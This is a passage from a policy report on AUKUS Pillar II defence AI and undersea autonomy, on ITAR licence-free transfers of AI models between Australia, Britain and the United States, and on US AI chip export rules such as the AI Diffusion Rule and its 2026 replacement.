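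Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said at the launch that the three countries were "putting real money" into the signature project. Britain has promised £150 million, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over a decade on a national programme for autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare that is much larger than the signature project, including A$1.7 billion on its own fleet of Ghost Shark vehicles.

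It is less clear how much AI the payloads will contain. Mako calls them AI-enabled, but the announcement by the Australian Department of Defence (2026) does not mention AI. The clearest example of autonomy is software that the British company DAS demonstrated off San Diego. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that the software lets undersea vehicles coordinate their tasks with less central control when communications are poor.

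### Compute, frontier models and safety standards

The Australian government's public account of Pillar II describes joint algorithms and exercises but no pooled compute, shared frontier model or joint safety standard. This account may be incomplete, since the partners may also have classified arrangements.

The department describes a formal project arrangement for hypersonic flight tests, with shared testing facilities and flights planned in all three countries. It describes no equivalent shared data centre or allocation of chips for AI. Small models that recognise vehicles or analyse sonar may not need shared computing power, but a jointly trained frontier model would.

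The models in the trials also appear to be specialised. A model that recognises tanks can be valuable on a battlefield without being able to write software or plan a cyberattack. The exchange of models at Upavon is a weak precedent for sharing frontier models, because losing control of a tank-recognition model would do far less damage than losing control of a frontier model.

The partners share a commitment to "safe and responsible AI", as the 2023 US announcement put it. A safety standard would have to be more specific, for example by setting the highest acceptable rate of false alarms or the amount of testing a model needs after retraining. Mako writes that the three countries differ in how they certify autonomous systems and in how they approach assurance, the process of gathering evidence that software works as it should. A developer could update the AI in a payload faster than any of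 the three countries could check it. If one country does not accept another's tests, it has to repeat them after each update or accept the risk of using an update it has not tested itself.

*Australia's AUKUS Pillar II opportunity*, from the Business Council of Australia, proposes an AI "sandpit" for testing and evaluation. A shared facility would let the partners compare their methods on the same system, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a pass.

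### Too many aims and too little equipment

Critics of Pillar II have long complained that it started with technologies instead of military problems. USSC's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* argues that the partners "put the cart before the horse". In August 2025 Abraham Denmark and Charles Edel, in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the priority areas "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused, it may become just a pile* (2025). Denmark was himself the Pentagon's senior AUKUS adviser at the time of the Upavon trial, which he praised as "a critical step".

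A related complaint is that successful demonstrations do not turn into equipment that forces can use. In June, Nockels said the claim that Pillar II had delivered nothing "could not be further from the truth", but that secrecy prevented him from describing much of the work. He listed unclassified achievements, including the P-8A algorithms, the remote control of Excalibur and an exercise in late 2025 that tested about 30 pieces of equipment from industry.

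His list refutes the charge of inactivity, but it consists almost entirely of tests, so it does not answer the complaint about equipment. Ghost Shark may be the strongest counterexample. Rafidiarimanda credits trials under AUKUS with helping to persuade Australia to buy a fleet, and Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said in October that vehicles were reaching the navy at an increasing rate. But Ghost Shark is an Australian purchase, developed with the American company Anduril, so it is weak evidence that three governments can field something they built together.

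The signature project gives Pillar II a specific product and a date, which answers part of the criticism. Edel remained cautious after its announcement, concluding in *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) that the partnership has built "the scaffolding for deterrence" and must now prove that it can bear weight.

### Escalation under water

Mako supports the signature project but worries that autonomous undersea vehicles could start or worsen a crisis. For example, a vehicle guarding a cable might mistake a foreign research drone for an attacker and move to block it, and the drone's software might treat the movement as hostile and respond. The two vehicles could exchange several moves before a human on either side knew about the first. Each government would then have to work out whether the other had acted deliberately, made a mistake or lost control of its software.

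Poor communications make this more plausible at sea than in the air. Radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so vehicles cannot always wait for instructions. The DAS software is useful because it lets them act without instructions, but that also makes them harder for a commander to stop. The danger also depends heavily on the payload, because misidentifying a vessel would produce a bad report if the vehicle carried only a camera but could sink the vessel if it carried a weapon.

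Mako reasons from how such systems work rather than from an actual incident, so the argument cannot be used to estimate how likely escalation is. It does support some inexpensive precautions. Mako wants the partners to agree on when vehicles may operate without direct human oversight, how the vehicles should avoid one another, and how governments would communicate quickly after an incident. Mako also recommends realistic tests with failing communications and ambiguous contacts. These measures would be easier to design into the first payloads than to add after all three navies had bought the payloads.

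The officials' public assurances are more general. The Australian Department of Defence says development will respect the partners' international legal obligations, and a scientist quoted in its TORVICE announcement called safe and ethical use "a priority". Neither assurance includes guidance for commanders on what a vehicle should do when it loses contact.

### Measuring success

On 3 December 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* by Bryce Barros. The paper recommends judging Pillar II by how well a capability performs against operational requirements that the partners have agreed, and by how long it takes to get from an agreed need to the first equipment in service. Barros would not measure success by the number of demonstrations.

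Barros would also change the order of work, so that the partners start with a shared military problem and experiment only on what existing equipment, different tactics or better interoperability could not solve. For submarine hunting, they might first agree how quickly a crew must find a quiet submarine in a given area. They would then compare an ordinary crew with one with more buoys or better procedures, and develop an algorithm only if neither was fast enough.

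By these measures, the public record looks thin:

| Activity | Performance against an agreed requirement | Time from agreed need to service |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon trial, 2023 | Models exchanged and retrained; no published requirement or error rate | No public sign of service after more than three years |
| TORVICE | Partners looked for weaknesses; no published pass mark | No public date for service |
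| Project Convergence, 2024 | Operator could find and destroy targets; no published requirement | Use promised "once proven", with no public date |
| P-8A algorithms, 2025 | Reportedly faster than human operators alone; no published figures | Used in an exercise; no public sign of routine service |
| 2026 exercises | Data exchange and a torpedo launch worked; no published requirement | Too early to judge |
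| Signature project | No results yet | First deliveries due in 2027 |

The phrase "once proven" comes from The Engineer's *AUKUS demonstrates military autonomy and AI sensing systems*. It shows why Barros wants requirements agreed in advance, because without them nobody outside the project can tell what would count as proof.

How fast the signature project appears depends on the starting date used. Measured from the announcement in May 2026, a delivery in 2027 would take between seven and 19 months, which is fast for military equipment. But the partners had already agreed on four operational problems in September 2024, including supplying forces under attack, as USSC's January brief notes. Measured from then, a payload that delivers supplies would take more than two years, and it might not be ready for use when a navy receives it. Governments could also make projects appear faster by waiting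 to declare a need until a product was nearly finished.

Neither measure covers safety unless the partners write safety into the requirements. They could require the P-8A algorithms to stay below a set rate of false alarms, or an undersea vehicle to stop and surface after losing contact for a set time. A vehicle that didn't meet that requirement would then count as a failure, even if it reached the navy quickly.

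Secrecy will limit what outsiders can check, but governments could publish more than they do. In October, ASPI's *Undersea power* (2026) called for a published capability report that would let Australia's Parliament judge AUKUS before the first submarine arrives. A similar report on Pillar II could state when the partners agreed on each need, when the equipment was first used and whether it passed its tests, without revealing secrets such as the range at which a sonobuoy can detect a submarine.

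## Moving AI technology between allies without export licences

Engineers in Australia, Britain and the United States can work on the same AI model only if the law lets them send it to one another. Until September 2024, an American company usually needed a State Department licence to send military software to Australia or Britain, even when the customer was the country's defence ministry. The three governments, which are partners in AUKUS, have since dropped that requirement for much of their defence trade, but some of the AI most useful for hunting submarines still needs a licence.

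### Why licences were a problem

Under ITAR, the US rules for military items, American control continues after delivery. The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) notes that a foreign owner needs separate approval to re-export equipment containing controlled items. An Australian company that put one American component in a drone therefore needed US approval to sell the drone to a third country. Some manufacturers avoided American parts and advertised their products as "ITAR-free".

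Export licensing rules suit missiles, which change little after delivery, better than AI models, which developers may retrain every few weeks. Companies could seek one agreement for a whole project instead of a licence for each shipment, but they often had to amend it when a partner joined or the work changed. Treaties that the United States signed with Britain and Australia in 2007 created some exemptions, but companies found them too narrow and cumbersome to use much.

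In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Australia and the United Kingdom from export licence requirements once they met its conditions. They had to align their export controls with those of the United States and offer it a comparable exemption (Thomson Reuters, *Key updates on International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, 2024). By April 2024 the department had updated Congress on its progress but had not certified either ally (Harris, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*, 2024). It certified both in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

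### The changes in each country

The exemption in section 126.7 of ITAR lets eligible parties in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States export, re-export or transfer military items to one another, and provide military services, without a licence, according to eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*. The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the notice that introduced the exemption, confirms that it covers technical data as well as hardware, so model weights can qualify. The exemption also covers trade that does not support an AUKUS project.

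The Commerce Department had already relaxed the EAR, its rules for civilian items. In April 2024 it removed most of the licence requirements that applied to Australia and Britain for reasons of national security, regional stability and missile technology, which put both countries in nearly the same position as Canada. vLex's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* presents the two departments' changes as parts of one effort, but the EAR change depends mainly on where the item is going and does not require companies to join a list of approved users. It did not protect Australian and British customers from the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

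Australia and Britain made matching changes. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 lets companies send most controlled technology to Britain and the United States without a permit, and creates new offences for passing it to other foreigners. Britain relied mainly on an open general licence, a standing permission that exporters register to use, alongside the new espionage offences in its National Security Act 2023.

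Each country keeps its own list of technologies that still need a licence. The State Department said in its final rule (Federal Register, 2025) that the three lists would never match perfectly because each country starts from a different set of controls. A company that sends a model from Boston to Adelaide and gets an improved version back may have to check two lists.

### The test, in order

An exporter, or an official checking a transfer under the US exemption, can work through five questions:

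1. Is the item on the US Excluded Technology List? If it is, the exporter needs a licence or a different exemption.
2. Is every party eligible? An American company must have registered with the State Department. An Australian or British company must be an Authorised User, which means that both its own government and the US government have vetted it. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically.
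3. Does the transfer stay within the three countries? Data on a server in Sydney is in Australia for this purpose, but data on a server in Singapore is outside the permitted area.
4. Is the item classified? The exemption covers classified items, but each party still has to follow its country's security rules, and Washington must still have agreed to release the secret.
5. Will anyone else receive it later? Sending it to a fourth country, or to an ineligible company in one of the three, requires separate US authorisation.

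Everyone with access to the item must be eligible, including a freight forwarder who handles it, and one ineligible party makes the exemption unavailable for the whole transaction. The exemption also has a value limit, set at the level where the State Department has to notify Congress, which companies apply to each shipment separately. It does not cover manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.

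Companies had asked for the exemption to cover forces deployed overseas and tests in international waters. The department replied that Congress had limited it to the three countries' territory. In December 2025 the department added a narrower exemption for contractors who support the three armed forces on site, which covers only items that originally left the United States under a licence or other approval.

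ITAR still covers anything an Australian company builds using American technical data it received under the exemption. That would almost certainly include a model retrained from American weights, even if all the new training data came from the Australian navy. The company could send the model to an Authorised User in Britain without a licence, but it would need the US government's permission to send it to Japan.

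### Which AI and undersea items still need a licence

The Excluded Technology List has no entry for AI, so an exporter has to check the equipment the AI model is used with by comparing the list with the US Munitions List, the catalogue of items under ITAR. The table draws on the State Department's 2024 notice and the Munitions List in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

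| Technology | Can it move under the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Sonar arrays that detect vessels or mines and also track, locate, classify or identify them | No, if they work below 20 kHz, have a bandwidth above 10 kHz, or can use sound sources and receivers in different places |
| A single underwater sensor that picks out man-made tones and locates their source | No |
| Systems that detect submarines without sound, for example by magnetism | Yes |
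| Systems that let undersea drones sense and attack targets together | Yes |
| Flight control for swarms of aerial drones | Yes, since the State Department narrowed its draft list in August 2024 |
| Electronic systems and software that analyse intercepted signals for intelligence | Not if classified |
| Design methods and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines | No |
| New military technology that fits no other category | No, unless the department specifically allows it |

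"Yes" in the table means only that the entries most relevant to the item don't exclude it. Other entries still could, such as those on missile technology and on features that prevent tampering.

The State Department's stricter first draft contained a separate exclusion for source code, which an ally needs to improve a system, but the department removed that exclusion before the exemption took effect.

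Under the remaining exclusions, software that coordinates a group of undersea drones can go to Australia without a licence, but the sonar classifiers that the drones use to identify submarines generally cannot. The difference has a security reason. A rival that obtained a classifier could learn which sounds give a submarine away and change its own submarines accordingly. Coordination software would reveal less about what the US Navy can hear.

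The partners used joint algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft in 2025, despite an apparent conflict with the sonar exclusions. They probably shared the algorithms by another route, such as an ordinary licence or the separate exemption for transfers by or for the US government. A licence requirement therefore does not stop a project that the governments want badly enough, and the licence-free area is most useful for trade between companies.

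The list can also restrict information about safety. Technical data under ITAR includes information needed to operate, test or repair a military item. If an American company found that its sonar model often mistook whales for submarines, it could need a licence to warn an ally about the fault in detail. The partners could avoid delays by making sure the original licence covers such reports.

### A worked example: a sonar model for Adelaide

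Suppose an American company wants to send an Australian company in Adelaide the weights and training recordings of a model that recognises submarines from their sound. The model is unclassified and works with a long array of underwater microphones that listens below 20 kHz. The Australian company is an Authorised User, but one of its engineers has only Canadian citizenship.

The model and its weights are ruled out at the first question because the array is on the excluded list, which also covers software and technical data directly related to it. The companies' eligibility and Australia's status as a close ally don't change this.

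Submarine recordings that the company collected to develop this system probably count as technical data for it, so the same limit applies to them. Recordings of cargo ships from a public research archive are probably not technical data for the system. If the company is unsure, it can ask the State Department for a ruling, and it would be unwise to send the recordings while it waits.

The American company therefore applies for a licence. The Canadian engineer is a smaller problem than the sonar, because a different part of ITAR, section 126.18(d), lets an approved foreign employer share unclassified items with some employees of other nationalities. Canadians can qualify because Canada is in NATO, but the employer still has to meet the section's other conditions.

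Now suppose the model finds submarines by the small disturbances they cause in the Earth's magnetic field instead of by sound. Such systems are on the Munitions List but not on the excluded list, so the model, its weights and its training data can go to Adelaide without a licence. The engineer can work on them under the same section as before. But her employer needs US authorisation to send the model to a subcontractor in Halifax, because Canada is outside the licence-free area.

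If the magnetic model were classified, the company could still send it under the exemption, but the engineer could not use it without further approval. Section 126.18(e) lets employers share classified items with Australian and British citizens who also hold another nationality, if they have a clearance equivalent to SECRET or higher. The engineer could therefore qualify by becoming an Australian citizen and obtaining the clearance, without giving up her Canadian passport.

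### Use, waiting times and complaints

By December 2025 more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become Authorised Users. That figure reflects interest in the exemption but does not measure how much they use it. The State Department's final rule gives no number or value for transfers made without a licence, and exporters do not have to notify the department before each one.

The department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against its excluded list. About 18% were for items that the list barred from the exemption, and the department processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. Under the 2024 rules, it aims to decide within 30 days if a request relates to an agreement between governments, and within 45 days otherwise. A wait of two or three weeks is tolerable for a project that lasts years, but it is more of a problem if a navy needs an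 urgent correction to a model and the existing licence does not cover the correction.

The other 82% does not show how much trade now moves freely, because the sample consisted of licence requests and left out transfers already made under the exemption. The sample also suggests that companies were still applying for licences for many items that were not on the list. Some probably had an ineligible partner or destination. Others may have preferred a familiar procedure, especially as the department had been fast-tracking every application for the two countries since September 2024. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the department now fast-tracks only applications that meet the eligibility criteria, which gives companies a reason to use the exemption where they can.

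Pressure to go further began almost immediately. *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (Robertson, 2024) reports that two senior House Republicans warned in October 2024 that restrictions on arms exports could hinder competition with China. In comments on the rule, one company called the process of becoming an Authorised User burdensome, lengthy and inconsistent between countries, and another said that unclear British guidance had caused delays. Exporters also wanted their screening software to check the list of users automatically. The department answered that it had simplified enrolment and was exploring improvements to the list.

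The department was less accommodating about the excluded technologies. One commenter objected that the entry on submarine know-how would disrupt the submarine programme and Pillar II. The department kept the entry, arguing that it needed to review such transfers to protect critical technology.

Another commenter described an American company advising the Australian Department of Defence on a classified signals-intelligence system without exporting any American hardware, software or data. The US State Department replied that the company would still need approval if the service itself was classified, because the department also regulates the use of American expertise. A machine-learning specialist could therefore need approval to advise an ally even without exporting any American code. However, working with Australian secrets would not by itself make the service classified.

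The December 2025 rule did not change the excluded list. At the May 2026 meeting where they announced the signature project on undersea vehicles, ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list, according to the US Department of War. Squire Patton Boggs thought this might be the meeting's most consequential result for industry. The ministers' commitment included no specific technologies or deadline. The sonar entries on the list matter most for joint work on AI.

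Missile technology will be harder to release. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), a guide from August, promotes the licence-free area for Australia's guided weapons programme as well as for AUKUS. Yet the list of technology excluded from that area covers most of what the United States controls under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles. US law requires some of these exclusions, so the State Department cannot remove them by itself.

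### What it cost everyone else

Australia had to tighten its own controls to obtain the exemption. Its earlier law mainly covered technology leaving the country. Under the 2024 Act, a person who gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside Australia without a required permit can go to prison for up to ten years. The American rule on deemed exports is similar. The Act also restricts transferring Australian technology from one foreign country to another and providing some military services to foreigners abroad.

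Researchers were among the strongest critics. The Australian Academy of Science warned that the changes would make collaboration easier with two countries and harder with the rest of the world. Scientists feared they would need permits for ordinary work with foreign colleagues and might be prosecuted for a mistake. This was a serious concern in AI research, which depends heavily on students and staff from China and India.

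The government replied that the reforms were necessary to secure licence-free trade with the United States, and that most research would be unaffected. It exempted fundamental research and listed 25 countries, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, whose citizens are largely exempt from the new offences. The Canadian engineer in Adelaide would therefore not need an Australian permit, but an Indian colleague without permanent residence probably would. The government's answer is convincing for university research that scientists intend to publish, but less convincing for applied work on military AI, where a small company now has to check the nationality of everyone on the team.

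Canada gained little from the new system. It has an older ITAR exemption with different conditions, and some companies asked the State Department to include Canada in the new system. The department declined because Congress had written the law for Australia and Britain only. It also rejected a proposal to let the AUKUS countries pass unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes partners under a general licence.

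The US government has since become more open to general licences. On 3 December 2026 Fleet White, the assistant secretary of state responsible for defence trade, said he expected the department to begin issuing them in January to ease transfers to close allies such as South Korea. According to The Korea Daily, he cited the AUKUS exemption as a similar measure. Unlike that exemption, which lets the partners share anything not on an excluded list, a general licence would cover only the types of product it names. White spoke of routine, low-sensitivity items, so the licences would help a South Korean shipyard buy parts but would probably not cover an AI model that identifies submarines.

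## Deciding which allies may buy AI chips

The licence-free area for Australia and Britain covers military technology, but AI chips count as civilian goods, so the US Commerce Department decides separately who may buy them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into one of three groups and set different terms for each. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The rule is still the most detailed public attempt to rank friendly countries by trust.

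### Three groups of countries

The first group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), a company based in one of these places could import chips there without a licence once it had certified that it would not pass them on. The department would normally refuse applications from Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Most of the world fell between these two groups and could buy limited amounts.

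Only 12 of the United States' 31 NATO allies were in the first group. The 19 left out included Poland, Portugal, Greece, Türkiye and the three Baltic states. The first group also included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with Washington. The rule split the European Union's single market, placing ten member states in the first group and 17 in the middle one.

The list does not include reasons for these choices. The Diplomat (2025) describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China, particularly on export controls. That fits Japan and the Netherlands, but it does not explain why Lithuania was left out. Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, and China restricted trade with Lithuania in response. Officials may have doubted that smaller countries could stop chips from being resold, or they may have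 wanted a short list.

Ownership mattered as much as location. A data centre in Germany with a Polish parent company was not treated as German, and one with a Chinese parent faced the same presumption of refusal as a buyer in Beijing.

### The arithmetic

The rule set its limits in "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The *Computing Power Glossary* lists Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. Nvidia's figures imply that the H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which leaves its score about the same.

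Dividing each limit by 15,824 gives the number of H100s it allowed:

| Limit | Points | Whole H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 |
| Country in the middle group, total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,924 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 99,848 |
| Approved company in one middle-group country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,002 |
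| The same company by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,020 |

The point totals were evidently meant as round numbers of H100s. The White House (2025) described the country limits as 50,000 and 100,000 advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware gives 1,700 for small orders and 320,000 for approved companies. Because the limits were in points, a newer chip with twice the H100's score would have used up an allowance twice as fast.

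The 50,000-chip allowance mainly limited local companies and public bodies that Washington had not approved. The department would normally grant their applications until the allowance ran out, and after that it would refuse them. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips going to approved companies did not count towards the allowance, and neither did small orders. Poland could therefore have hosted several hundred thousand H100s if Washington had approved the companies that owned them.

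### Limits on trusted companies

A company based in the first group could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as the United Arab Emirates.

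Companies based in countries in the middle group could seek approval for one country at a time, up to the limits in the table. The guidelines also called for an agreement between their government and the United States.

Both kinds of approval came with security conditions. Companies had to vet staff, remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains and report twice a year how many chips they had in each facility. Server rooms could not have windows. To buy chips, approved companies would also have had to follow *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the 2024 Five Eyes guidance that was voluntary for everyone else.

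The rule also controlled model weights. According to JD Supra, it covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations, roughly what 50,000 H100s could do in 58 days at 40% of their rated speed. A middle-group country's basic allowance was therefore enough to train such a model, so the rule needed restrictions on training as well as limits on chips.

Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but an exception covered most transfers to companies from the first group. The department would normally refuse applications for anyone else. The control also applied to models trained abroad on American chips. It would have loosened as open models improved, because it exempted any closed model trained with less computing than would be needed to match the best open model. Unlike the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, it did not restrict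 hosted access.

### What applies in December 2026

BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but it remained in law for another 18 months. During that time, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. A new interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and repealed most of the old one, including the control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) says the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and adds five more countries because of the risk of diversion.

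| Destination | Does an exporter need a licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia | Generally not, unless the buyer has a Chinese parent or will rent out substantial computing power to Chinese companies |
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states | Yes; large sales have followed deals between governments |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, since November 2026, with an exception for American-owned buyers |
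| China | Yes |

Most allies are therefore better off than they were under the Diffusion Rule. Poland's chip purchases are no longer capped, for example, and a Polish company can generally buy chips on the same terms as a German one.

The main new restriction concerns who uses a data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that Chinese companies could previously rent American chips in other countries because US controls did not bar data centres from selling them remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of computing power (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The limit applies worldwide, including in Britain and Japan, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February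 2027 to obtain a licence.

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round shipment controls. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule, which suggests that an ally should not raise objections only with the Commerce Department.

For the Gulf states, bilateral deals matter more than general rules. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance or build data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those it built at home with American chips. That November the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 systems each, or the equivalent. Each authorisation exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country, although the rule would eventually have let an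 approved company buy more.

Policy on China has also become less strict in one respect. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to export chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The H200, which has the same rated performance as the H100 but more memory, would have counted against Poland's allowance under the Biden rule a year earlier.

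### Promotion without permission

The American AI Exports Program is the Trump administration's main effort to increase sales of AI abroad. It began with an executive order in July 2025, and according to Baker Botts it promotes five-part "full-stack" packages. A foreign government could buy chips, data systems, models, security and applications together from a group of companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited such groups to apply between April and June. According to the Federal Register (2026), applicants would receive a decision within 60 days of their proposal being found complete, so even late applicants should have had an answer by about the end of September.

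MeriTalk reports that the administration has since announced new funding arrangements, including a World Bank fund, at the AI summit in India. These could help poorer countries that Washington trusts but that cannot afford a data centre. But the executive order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so a buyer in Thailand or Saudi Arabia may still need a licence for the chips.

Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries formed in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, does not replace a licence either. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that the group had 24 members by June and that 35 countries had endorsed its joint statement on AI. In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat protecting supply chains for critical technology as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's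 *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Membership gives a government a say in discussions about supply chains, which may be valuable, but it does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore joined Pax Silica at the start, yet the November rule still added it and four other countries to the licence list.

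### The machines that make chips

Refusing to sell China chips achieves less if China can make its own, so the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines. It needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to do this. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the older generation of lithography machines, which can still produce fairly advanced chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes much of the equipment for other steps in chipmaking.

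In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. This put those companies at a disadvantage, because Dutch and Japanese competitors could take over some of their Chinese business. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands had kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, under American pressure, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the more advanced older-generation machines too.

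Washington obtained Dutch and Japanese cooperation partly through persuasion and partly through leverage. Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines contain American technology, and the United States claims the right to control some foreign products on that basis. When it extended this claim to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. An ally could therefore keep making its own licensing decisions if it adopted rules close enough to the American ones.

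The delay let Chinese factories buy equipment that was still available, and China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. Keeping the controls aligned also takes continuous work. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *U.S. Allies' Export Controls*, count four far-reaching American updates in the last months of the Biden administration alone. Each update can leave an ally's rules out of date, and the ally needs legal authority and political will to change them. No standing body coordinates these changes among allies as CoCom did during the Cold War.

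### Choosing by alliance or by conditions

A government that sells chips can favour its treaty allies, or it can sell to anyone who meets its conditions on security and investment. Favouring allies is quicker because officials do not have to investigate each buyer. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the strictest version, in which the most advanced technology goes only to a small group that would certainly include the Five Eyes countries.

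A defence treaty is a promise to fight together, which is weak evidence that a country's customs officers will find chips hidden in a shipment of servers. Thailand, a US treaty ally, is on the November list because of the risk of diversion, while India, which has no such treaty, is not.

The allies left out may also resent their exclusion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that supported the Diffusion Rule's security aims, said the rule's complexity and broad use of controls had caused substantial concern among international partners. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from partners and allies before the rule was abandoned. The rule did not last long enough to show whether excluded countries would have done more than protest. Critics also had a practical objection, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expressed by contrasting the earlier simple line around China with a system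 that dictated where chips could go and how owners must secure them.

Conditions on chip sales can change a buyer's behaviour in ways that a treaty cannot. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the Diffusion Rule's approvals gave other companies in the middle group a similar reason to move away from Chinese technology. So far the conditions have mostly concerned theft and diversion, but a government could also offer chips to buyers that accept AI safety rules.

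Investment is a poor substitute for security conditions. A promise to build data centres in Ohio shows that the buyer is rich and wants good relations with Washington, but not that it will guard its chips in Abu Dhabi. Tom's Hardware notes that the Diffusion Rule did not require foreign buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. If investment becomes a condition of access, Portugal could find it harder to buy chips than a wealthier state with weaker ties to the United States.

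Smuggling is a problem for either method. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is almost six times a middle-group country's basic allowance under the Biden rule. The estimate is very uncertain because smuggling is secret, but more direct evidence appeared in late 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats had demanded records on a diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, to find out whether officials mishandled it. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to PBS News, Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

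The Diffusion Rule might not have stopped the smuggling, because limits on legal sales can make illegal ones more profitable. CNAS warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to a rush of stockpiling and smuggling, and urged the government not to write rules it lacked the capacity to enforce.

The evidence that refused buyers will switch to Chinese chips is weaker. The Diplomat predicted that the Diffusion Rule might have the opposite of its intended effect, and the Foundation for American Innovation describes a massive Chinese effort to become self-sufficient in chips. For now China has little to sell, because Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips themselves. Washington has also tried to discourage foreign buyers. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that on the day BIS abandoned the rule,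 it issued guidance on how an existing export prohibition applies to advanced Chinese chips. The risk that buyers will switch is a better argument against a permanent refusal than a temporary one, since a country that expects to wait ten years for American chips has good reason to help a Chinese supplier grow.

An official judging a sale would learn more from the buyer's ownership, customer list and regular chip counts than from its country's treaties. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved companies in the middle group to report their customers and chips every six months. The November rule depends more on what the exporter knows about how the buyer will use the chips, and an exporter that wants the sale has little reason to investigate closely.

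## Giving allies access to frontier models, and withdrawing it

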